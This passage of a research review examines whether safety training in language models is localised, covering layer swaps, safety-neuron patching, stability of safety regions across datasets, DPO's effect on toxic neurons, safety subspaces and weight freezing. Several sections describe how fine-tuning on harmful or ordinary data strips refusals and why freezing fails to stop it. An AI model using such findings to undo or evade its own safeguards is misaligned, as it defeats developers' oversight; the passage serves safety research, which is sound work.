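Zong and colleagues have good evidence that the effects of safety training are concentrated in MLP weights and depend on many blocks at once, but their evidence supports only a slight concentration at particular depths.

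### Swaps in other models

A larger run of middle layers can transfer much of a model's safety behaviour. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the already aligned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 English safety examples and others on ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then built hybrids that took the middle 20 of the 32 layers from the safety copy and the rest from a language copy.

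Averaged over the four languages, the language copies gave unsafe answers to 53.9% of harmful requests, the safety copy to 24.2% and the hybrids to 31.5%. The middle layers thus closed 75% of the gap, but they make up 63% of the network, so this is only slightly more than we would expect if safety were spread evenly across the layers. Another version of the method chose layers according to how much each kind of training had changed them, and did no better on average (31.4%).

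*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) reports the reverse swap, in which researchers built a safer model by merging weights from different models, then returned selected layers to their base weights. Safety scores fell for most layers on all three benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that the gains come from many layers. This swap tests whether a layer is necessary, so the result is compatible with the weak effect of single blocks in Zong and colleagues' second pair. If refusal needs many layers at once, removing one will weaken it even though adding one to a base model has little effect.

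### Copying the activations of safety neurons

The relevant parts of a model may be a few neurons in each of many layers, rather than whole layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave each pretrained model ordinary instruction training, then safety training with DPO. The training only rescaled the outputs of MLP neurons and left the original weights unchanged, so that each neuron would keep its meaning throughout.

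They ran the instruction-tuned and safety-trained versions on the same answers and gave each neuron a change score:

S = √(average over answer tokens of (a − a′)²)

Here a is the neuron's activation before safety training and a′ is its activation afterwards. A neuron whose activation goes from 0.2 to 0.5 at one token and from 0.4 to 0 at another scores about 0.35. Chen and colleagues selected the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model.

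To test these neurons, the researchers ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied the neurons' activations into the less safe model, which then predicted the next token. They added that token to the text and repeated the process until the answer was complete. This lets the effect develop over a whole answer, whereas ordinary activation patching usually measures only the effect on the next token.

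A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores for safer answers. The table shows the results on the main test set. The last two columns give the share of the gap between the base model and the safety-trained model that the copied activations closed.

| Model | Share of neurons copied | Score before → after copying | Safety-trained model's score | Gap closed, from instruction-tuned model | Gap closed, from pretrained model |
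|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 → −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 → −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 66% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 → −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues report that copying these neurons recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety, and the later published version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, repeats the figure. This figure appears to be based on final scores, so it includes safety that the instruction-tuned model already had. In Gemma, for example, the final score was 93% of the safety-trained model's, but copying closed only 81% of the gap between the instruction-tuned and safety-trained models. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, copying closed 71 to 82% of the gap across the three models.

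These effects are still large for so few neurons. Copying equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and the effect fell quickly for neurons with lower change scores. The models also predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. These results are the best evidence so far that a sparse set of activations is enough to produce most of the effect of safety training.

This doesn't show that safety training acts only on those neurons. In Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the selected neurons are in late layers, so copying their activations also copies the effects of changes in earlier layers. The training method also acted only on MLP neurons, so the study can't show how much attention would have changed if it had been trained too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training all the weights might give different results.

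The neurons are spread over many layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and are mostly in the first and last layers in Gemma. Safety can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons but not at any one depth.

These neurons also affect helpfulness. Chen and colleagues separately trained the models to be more helpful and found that about 15,000 of the neurons with high change scores also had high scores for safety training. When they copied those neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe one, all three models became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made them safer and less helpful. The two kinds of training seem to use many of the same neurons in different ways, which is roughly what we would expect on the distributed view.

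### Copying a whole layer's activations

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, makes a stronger claim about depth. The study used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each request x, it measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected one y⁻:

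Δ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured the change in Δ. The change was large for the middle layers and small for the early and late ones, and Chaudhury concluded that alignment is localised in a narrow band around layer 8.

This result provides little evidence about refusal, because the study mixes examples of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model can learn to give clearer cooking advice without refusing more often. The study also covers only one small model and doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of instruction tuning.

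The pattern across layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, the base model's output should almost match the tuned model's, so the effect there should be close to the true difference between the two models. A small effect at the last layer would mean that the two models barely differ on this measure, and that patching a middle layer makes the base model favour preferred answers more strongly than the tuned model does. That would look more like a mismatch between the tuned activations and the base layers above them than the transfer of a learned preference.

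The effect at layer 9, about 160 units of log-probability, may also reflect differences in answer length, which the measure does not adjust for. If a rejected answer is 100 tokens longer than the preferred one, a patch that lowers the log-probability of every token by 1.6 raises Δ by 160 without changing any preference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage to a model can improve this kind of difference score. Chaudhury's control is evidence against damage as the full explanation, because patching in random noise had almost no effect.

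The supporting analyses are weak too. In a regression, layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the two models' activations predicted the gain in Δ, but a larger distance predicted a smaller gain (coefficient −0.18). In the reverse test, copying base activations into the tuned model hardly changed its preferences. Even if the results are taken at face value, the middle layers would therefore be sufficient for the effect but not necessary.

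Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, did use a measure of refusal, and they identified the final layer, at the opposite end of the network, as the main cause of the switch between refusing and complying. They compared an aligned model with a copy that had lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They swapped the two models' residual-stream vectors at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time. Their measure was the score of the most likely refusal word minus that of the most likely compliant word.

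The method favours that answer, because copying the final layer's vector would restore the refusal wherever in the network it arose.

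## Whether different datasets point to the same region

The removal and transfer studies each used particular collections of harmful requests to search for safety-related parts. If a model has a safety region, searches with other requests should find it too. In Zong and colleagues' searches, the same block ranked first on every test set, but the order of the others varied. Li, Su and colleagues tested this directly by running each of several published search methods on ten datasets.

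Two of their criteria for a safety region are that changing it should change safety behaviour (reliability) and should not change other abilities (locality). The ten-dataset test checks the third, *convergent identifiability*, which requires searches with different safety datasets to find the same region, even if each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

### Ten searches with each method

Li, Su and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts that all ten searches found divided by the number that at least one search found:

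IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|

Here S₁ is the set of parts found with the first dataset, and so on. For two sets, this is the Jaccard index.

Two of the methods, SNIP and Wanda, score individual weights. SNIP is the loss-based score that Wei and colleagues used, and Wanda estimates how much removing a weight would change its layer's output. The third, from Zhao and colleagues, searches for "neurons", meaning rows or columns of a weight matrix. The fourth, NLSR, works on LoRA add-ons, each a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Its safety region consists of the largest entries in the small matrices. The safety-layers method gave no region to compare.

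For each method, one dataset came from the original paper and the other nine were samples from a single public collection. Li, Su and colleagues repeated each comparison after excluding the parts that the same method rated important for ordinary instructions. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for single weights, different cut-offs.

| Method | Unit | IoU of ten regions | IoU after subtracting utility parts |
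|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' search | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA entry | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA entry | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A method that always found the same region would score 1. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset.

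The LoRA results are the hardest to interpret because different pairs of small matrices can have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of the first matrix and the matching two rows of the second moves the large entries but leaves the product unchanged. Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way and still appear to have different safety regions.

### What a score of 0.29 means

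At the strictest cut-off, the top 1% of weights, SNIP had an IoU of 0.29 on Llama 2 7B. A ten-way IoU can be this low even when the searches mostly agree. If each of ten searches finds 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and the other 20 appear in no other search, the union contains 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights and the IoU is 80/280, or about 0.29. Any two of these searches would have an IoU of 80/120, or about 0.67.

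A much smaller core of about 31 weights could also give a score of 0.29, if each weight outside the core appeared in nine of the ten searches. The ten-way score alone therefore shows only that between 31% and 80% of each region is common to all ten. For the Mistral LoRA regions, which score 0.01, the common share is at most about 9%.

The observed overlap is far higher than chance would produce, so the searches clearly find something in common. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, an IoU of about 0.005. For ten random selections, the IoU would be practically zero.

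Scores at different cut-offs aren't directly comparable, because larger selections overlap more by chance. Two random 9% selections would score about 0.05. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014), a study of medical prediction, uses a measure that corrects for this. If two searches each select k of d parts and have r in common, their consistency index is

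(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

This measure is 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. Two selections of 100 weights out of 10,000 that share 80 weights score 0.80. Li, Su and colleagues acknowledge that IoU is a narrow measure and that others could complement it.

### Most of the common core also serves ordinary tasks

A large common core would support the localised view only if it were specific to safety. Subtracting the parts that matter for ordinary tasks would have left the IoU unchanged if those parts were equally common inside and outside the core. The IoU fell, so they must be more common inside it.

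In Llama 2, at least 88% of the neurons that all ten of Zhao and colleagues' searches found also ranked as important for ordinary instructions. The IoU was 0.62, so all ten searches found 62 of every 100 neurons that any search found. Subtracting the neurons important for ordinary instructions lowered the IoU to 0.16. Even if the subtraction removed none of the other 38 neurons, only about 7 of the 62 can have survived, since 7/(7 + 38) is about 0.16. If it removed some of the 38, even fewer survived. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 82 to 85% for the other three models.

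Wanda looks more stable than SNIP partly because it multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input, so a large weight can score highly on almost any text. In Llama 2 7B, with cut-offs of 1% for both safety and utility, subtracting the top utility weights removed at least 66% of Wanda's common core and at least 39% of SNIP's.

The neurons found in every search are mostly ones that ordinary tasks also use, while those that seem specific to safety vary much more between searches. This favours the distributed view, on which refusal relies on general language skills. The neurons found in every search may still matter for safety. For example, the model may need a neuron that helps it understand "break into" both to refuse a burglary request and to summarise a crime novel. Other neurons may only process the format of a request, and finding those is not evidence about how refusal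 works.

### Topic, source and sampling noise

Different datasets could point to different regions because different harms engage different parts of the model, or because each search is noisy. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection and were almost identical in average meaning, so differences between their regions would more likely come from noise.

For Zhao and colleagues' neurons in Llama 3, after the subtraction, adding the last of the nine similar datasets to the comparison lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, while adding the original paper's dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The source of the requests clearly matters, but the final IoU was 0.19, so it must have been only about 0.25 for the nine similar datasets alone. A difference in topic therefore can't explain most of the shortfall from perfect agreement, which was already there before the original paper's dataset was added.

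Li, Su and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or human trafficking, and tested whether datasets closer in meaning had regions that overlapped more. For single weights, the correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77, so searches on similar topics tended to find similar weights. This evidence is thin, because five datasets give only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama 2 7B were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). For neurons, with twelve datasets, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28. The neuron regions may still have differed between datasets, but those differences had little to do with topic.

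The test also provides a comparison missing from Zhao and colleagues' finding that typically less than 30% of one language's safety neurons are also safety neurons in another. All ten English datasets had 48% of their neurons in common, so any two had at least that much in common. If the cut-offs in the two studies are comparable, changing the language matters more than changing the English requests.

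Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *NeST*. They trained probes to distinguish harmful from benign prompts using MLP activations, then selected the hidden units with unusually large positive probe weights. Across ten models, the units selected with two different harmful datasets had an average IoU of 0.90. Much of the difference from the ten-dataset test comes from comparing only two sets. If ten sets overlapped only in units shared by all ten, and each pair scored 0.90, the IoU of all ten would be about 0.65, close to the score for Zhao and colleagues' neurons before the subtraction.

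Their result is also about where probes can detect harm, which is a weaker claim than one about where refusal happens. Both searches used the same benign prompts, from a collection of reasoning questions, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise that collection. When Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the random seed, the IoU averaged 0.77, lower than when they changed the harmful dataset, so some of the instability comes from the search procedure.

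Searches for the parts of a model behind other behaviours also give unstable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the circuit (a subnetwork said to produce a behaviour) changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied one model on one task and found that circuits from different analytic choices had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that safety is *unusually* distributed. To show that, researchers would need to run the ten-dataset test on another narrow behaviour and compare the results.

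### No region, vague edges or compensation

Li, Su and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The circuitry relevant to safety may be distributed and change with the input, leaving no fixed region. A region may exist but have edges too vague to locate precisely. Or other neurons may take over a region's function when someone freezes it.

If the circuitry depends on the input, removing a region found with cybercrime requests should stop the model refusing those requests but have less effect on requests about drugs. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on answering harmful requests rather than refusing them. They looked for weights that help a jailbroken model produce harmful answers, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. Zeroing the weights found with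 one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of almost every other kind. The sets of weights found with different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with weights for answering trivia questions. Zeroing random weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

This is evidence that the weights do not depend strongly on the topic of the requests, at least for producing harmful answers. The requests used to find the weights came from AdvBench, and the effect also held on test requests from a separate collection.

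Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested whether neurons found using some datasets also affect refusal on another. In ten models that accept both images and text, they used text requests from three collections to find 48 to 130 safety neurons per model (here, single entries in the outputs of attention or MLP components). Setting these neurons to their average values on safe requests lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on unseen requests from the same collections. On a fourth collection, refusal fell by 2 to 21 points, a smaller drop in every model than on the original three. What the search found therefore seems partly general and partly specific to the requests used.

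If the second explanation is right, searches should differ mainly in which parts they select near the cut-off. Behrouzi and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ between random seeds, but don't demonstrate it. Orgad and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they left their top-ranked weights alone and removed a similar number from the next ranks, harmful answers still decreased, though by less, so some weights below the cut-off also mattered. Comparing the full rankings from different datasets, instead of only the selected sets, would test this explanation directly.

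The redundancy that makes compensation possible could explain the low overlap for weights and neurons. If many interchangeable parts have nearly equal scores, small differences between datasets will determine which ones are selected. Compensation alone can't explain the low overlap, because these methods score the parts of an intact model, where parts have nothing to compensate for yet.

To look for backup neurons, Li, Zhang and colleagues silenced the neurons from their first search and searched again, then repeated this once. They found only 38 to 78% of the eventual total in the first round. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. They conclude that the neurons found in later rounds are backups. But they tested a limited number of candidates in each round and excluded those already confirmed, so in later rounds they may have reached candidates they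 missed in the first. Repeating the search without silencing anything would show how many of the later neurons are backups.

Even when a backup seems to have switched on after a part is removed, it may not have. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies parts that already oppose the removed part in the intact model. Suppose one part adds 10 to the evidence for an answer, and a second part responds by subtracting 3, leaving 7. Deleting the first part also ends the subtraction, so the evidence falls by 7 instead of 10. The smaller drop makes it look as if a backup has added 3, although none has switched on.

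Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed a part's signal to test whether later parts were spares or opposed it. A spare part should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level, whereas an opposing part should respond in proportion throughout. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of them opposed the original signal. None of these studies ran the same test on refusal. Doing so could show whether the model recruits new parts or merely loses some opposition.

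### Different regions can have the same effect

Li, Su and colleagues stress that they are showing that the search methods are inconsistent, and do not deny that changing the regions has worked in particular settings. Searches can find different regions even when changing any one of those regions works. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a total, and the model refuses if the total is at least 8. Removing any three of them stops the refusal. One search might pick neurons 1, 2 and 3, and another 4, 5 and 6. The IoU of the two sets would be zero, but removing either set would stop the refusal, while removing three neurons from elsewhere in the network would do nothing.

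Orgad and colleagues compared two sets of weights in Llama 3.1 8B, one found by their own method and one by that of Wei and colleagues. Removing either set weakened refusal in similar ways, yet they report an overlap of only 0.02%. But Wei and colleagues' set is roughly 2,600 times as large. If the figure is intersection over union (IoU), it could not have exceeded about 0.04% even if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one, and 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger.

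## What training changes in the weights, and whether freezing a region protects it

Removal and search studies start from a model that already refuses. Comparing the model's weights before and after safety training shows which parts the training changed. Researchers have also frozen suspected safety regions and trained the rest of the model on new data. If refusal depended only on the frozen region, the model should still refuse after that training.

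### How GPT-2 learned to avoid toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an influential early comparison, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language rather than refusal. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

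To see how, they split each MLP's output into the contributions of its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and σ is its nonlinear function. The input weights kᵢ determine when neuron i becomes active, and the output weights vᵢ determine what it adds to the residual stream. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then picked out the 128 neurons whose output weights were closest in direction to the probe. Several of these neurons clearly promote swear words or insults. Subtracting a single neuron's output vector from the final layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

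DPO barely changed the weights of these neurons or the rest of the model, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons were still less active, because many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the vectors they received. Suppose a toxic neuron becomes active when k · x is above zero, and for some prompt it is 0.5. If ten earlier layers each shift x enough to lower k · x by 0.07, it falls to −0.2 and the neuron stays off, even though its own weights haven't changed.

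Lee, Bai and colleagues describe the effect of training as an offset, distributed over the layers, that lets the model bypass its toxic neurons. The model kept its ability to produce toxic text, and they could restore the behaviour by making those neurons easier to activate. On this account, the weights that training changed are not the ones that produce toxic text.

### How much of the effect goes through toxic neurons

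Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that the weight changes are small and widely spread, but dispute that they work mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons. (Lee is a co-author of this reply.) They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages. If the first account were complete, this should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity.

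It reproduced 2% to 24% of the fall, as the table shows. The last column gives the result of patching every MLP neuron that contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO than before.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 117% |

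*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), which switched toxic neurons off instead of patching them, put their share at 31.8%.

The neurons in the last column moved away from toxicity and make up 52 to 58% of all MLP neurons. The others moved towards it, so the overall reduction in toxicity is the difference between two large opposing changes. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, according to whether their output weights pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. The earlier account covers only the group with positive activations and output weights pointing towards toxicity. In Llama, patching that entire group, about 61,000 neurons, reproduced 3% of the effect, no more than patching the top 256 had. Adding the other groups one at a time raised this to 12%, then 41%, then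 85%.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers half the MLP neurons, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues selected them for having moved in the right direction. This left out the neurons that moved the wrong way, which is probably why the patch could outperform DPO itself. The small effect of the toxic neurons is more informative, though it is still large for their number. In Llama, 256 neurons are about 0.06% of the total, so a 3% share of the effect is more than 50 times what an even spread across neurons would give.

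Small changes to many neurons can be enough to reduce toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues altered the activations of 55% of the neurons in each original model by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had with DPO in all four models, but their text matched reference passages less closely.

They suggest that the changes are spread out because DPO penalises departures from the original model's predictions. They also argue that training which only thinly masks harmful abilities leaves a model vulnerable to small disruptions anywhere in the network. This would explain why safety can be fragile even if it isn't located in a particular region, but they did not test the explanation on jailbreaks or refusal.

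Avoiding toxic words also differs from refusing because it affects word choices throughout a text, whereas the decision to refuse usually shows in the first few words. Avoiding toxic words might well involve more neurons as a result. For harmful requests, Chen and colleagues reproduced most of the effect of DPO by copying 3 to 6% of the MLP neurons, which is far more than 256 neurons but far fewer than half of the total.

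### A change in every weight that affects only some inputs

A change can be spread over a whole weight matrix and still be very selective in its effects. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found this in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with some text, and the combination determined whether it was unsafe, much as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. During safety training, the models learned to answer unsafe inputs with one special token and to carry out the operation on safe ones.

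The researchers subtracted an MLP weight matrix before safety training from the same matrix afterwards. Singular value decomposition writes the difference ΔW as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input a, the first part adds σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ to the matrix's output. It therefore affects only inputs that have a component along v₁, and it shifts the output along u₁.

Suppose training adds only one such part to a 4 × 4 matrix, with σ = 1, u = (½, ½, ½, ½) and v = (½, ½, −½, −½). All 16 weights change, each by ¼ up or down. The change adds u to the output for an unsafe input of (½, ½, −½, −½), but has no effect on a safe input of (½, ½, ½, ½), whose dot product with v is zero. Counting the altered weights would make the change look distributed, although it adds only one direction to the output and acts on only one kind of input.

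Jain and colleagues found that a few directions accounted for most of the effect of ΔW, the change safety fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. These directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and their outputs were nearly orthogonal to the original matrix's main output directions. Scaling ΔW beyond its full size in a model trained by supervised fine-tuning made the model more robust to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. The artificial jailbreaks that succeeded produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them.

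The artificial training task may exaggerate how narrow the change is. Every unsafe input had the same one-token answer, which would tend to make the model push them all in one direction. After training, a single axis accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. Labunets' experiment with more varied refusals, described earlier, suggests that real safety training could spread the change over more dimensions.

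The study by Jain and colleagues also can't show that training changes late layers most. They concentrated on the last two layers because safe and unsafe activations were furthest apart there, but activations at those layers also reflect changes in earlier layers. They found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pretrained models with chat models, so those results don't isolate safety training.

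### Testing the alignment update for a safety subspace

If safety training changes a model's weights along a few directions, developers might be able to protect those directions during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

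For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

They decomposed it as above and took its k strongest output directions as the candidate safety subspace. If the columns of U are these directions, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any other update within the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful update. They split each update in this way, added one part to the aligned model and discarded the other.

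If the subspace were specific to safety, the part of the harmful update inside it should have done much of the damage, and the part of the maths update inside it should have taught the model little. For comparison, the researchers repeated the projection with randomly chosen directions of the alignment update and with directions from a random matrix. All three kinds of subspace kept about the same share of an update's squared size, so any difference in behaviour should come from the choice of directions.

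The table gives the share of each update's full effect that remained when half of the directions were kept. The effects are the gain in accuracy on a school maths test and the rise in harmfulness, which GPT-4o mini scored from 1 to 5. The random columns average the two controls.

| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Rise in harmfulness, top directions | Rise in harmfulness, random |
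|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

In every model, the top directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these top directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether the model is learning maths or learning to be harmful.

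They also say that the directions amplify the two kinds of learning equally, but their results don't fully support this. On average, the top directions preserved 13 percentage points more of the maths gain than random ones did, and 23 points more of the rise in harmfulness. The gap was wider for harmfulness in four of the five models, though only slightly in Llama 3.2. Some of this could be noise, especially in the maths results. Qwen2.5 7B gained only seven points of accuracy, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the share preserved by about 14 percentage points. The results rule out a clean separation between the two kinds of learning, but a partial one is still possible.

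### Removing the top directions

Ponkshe and colleagues next ran an experiment closer to what a developer might do. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions. A useful filter would have reduced harmfulness and kept most of the maths performance.

Removing more directions lowered both maths performance and harmfulness. Removing the top directions lowered maths performance more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so the supposed safety subspace was a worse filter than a random one. Scores on a general knowledge test and refusal rates on harmless questions hardly changed in the two models checked, so neither a general breakdown nor over-refusal explains the result. Restricting the projection to a single layer did not separate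 safety from learning at any of the ten layers tested in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

This is good evidence against the filter, but weaker evidence about how the model stores safety. The filter relies on harmful training undoing safety along the same directions that created it. Harmful training could instead bypass refusal along other directions, as DPO bypassed GPT-2's toxic neurons without altering them.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for safety directions outside the top alignment subspace, by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

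‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. The harmful update and the alignment update affect safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should have made them overlap strongly. They overlapped more than chance would predict, but the harmful and maths updates overlapped more with each other, at every layer of every model.

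However, the harmful and maths updates were also alike in that both came from short fine-tuning runs on the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update reflects all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. That training covers following instructions and often solving maths problems, so it is unsurprising that the update's strongest directions help with maths.

The researchers tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B on safe answers alone. The main results held, but these models were not very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. A version of Llama 3.2 1B that they trained with DPO on safety data showed the same pattern. A stronger test would start with a model that already follows instructions, train it on safety data until it reliably refuses harmful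 requests, and use only the weight change from that safety training.

### Whether this contradicts a single refusal direction

Removing one direction from the residual stream stops many models from refusing. The weight experiments aren't evidence against such a refusal direction, because matrices in many layers can write along it.

Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activation vectors for 5,000 maths prompts and for 5,000 from each of two collections of harmful prompts, then measured how much the main directions of the three sets overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts, and the researchers found no evidence of a distinct safety subspace.

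Such a test can easily miss a refusal direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts both vary along the same 100 axes of subject and style, with an average squared length of 10 along each. On one further axis, all harmful prompts sit at +3 and all harmless ones at −3. That axis separates the groups perfectly, but accounts for only 9 of the 1,009 units of squared length, or 0.9%. A test that keeps the strongest directions until they account for 90% of the total would leave it out. Even if the test included the axis, it would count the axis as *shared*, because both groups extend along it and the overlap does not depend on which way they point.

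The result therefore does not show that harmful and harmless prompts are inseparable in activation space, where linear probes separate them well. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model. They reject the stronger assumption, behind several defences, that there is a stable subspace that encodes only safety and that developers can edit or protect without affecting what the model learns. Their final statement that safety "is not linearly separable" is too broad if they mean it to cover activations too.

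### When freezing fails

The simplest way to protect a safety region is to freeze it during training. Wei and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the others on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
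|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or 100 examples, freezing nearly half the weights made no difference. Freezing two thirds lowered the rate from 94% to 89% after 100 examples, a difference of five requests. Freezing helped more after ten examples, but this may have little to do with safety, because a model with most of its weights frozen might learn less from so few examples. Freezing an equal number of random weights would test this.

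Fine-tuning may get around the frozen weights without the new pathways that Wei and colleagues suspect. Suppose a safety region adds 6 to the log-odds of refusing, and the rest of the network subtracts 2. The total is 4, so the model refuses about 98% of the time. Deleting the region leaves −2, and the model refuses only about 12% of the time, so the region is necessary for refusal. Freezing the region and training the rest of the network until it subtracts 8 also leaves −2, so refusal falls just as far even though the region has not changed.

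Freezing a third or even two thirds of a model's weights also leaves many that training can change. With two thirds frozen, Llama 2 7B still has more than 2 billion trainable weights. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a second failure, in which Poppi and colleagues froze safety-related parameters in multilingual models and still could not guarantee safety after fine-tuning.

Peng and colleagues found a "safety basin" around an aligned model's weights. Random changes within it left safety intact, while fine-tuning moved the weights out of it. This counts against the idea that any small disruption can break safety. The direction of the change also matters, and freezing some weights does not prevent fine-tuning from moving the others in a damaging direction.

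### When freezing seems to help

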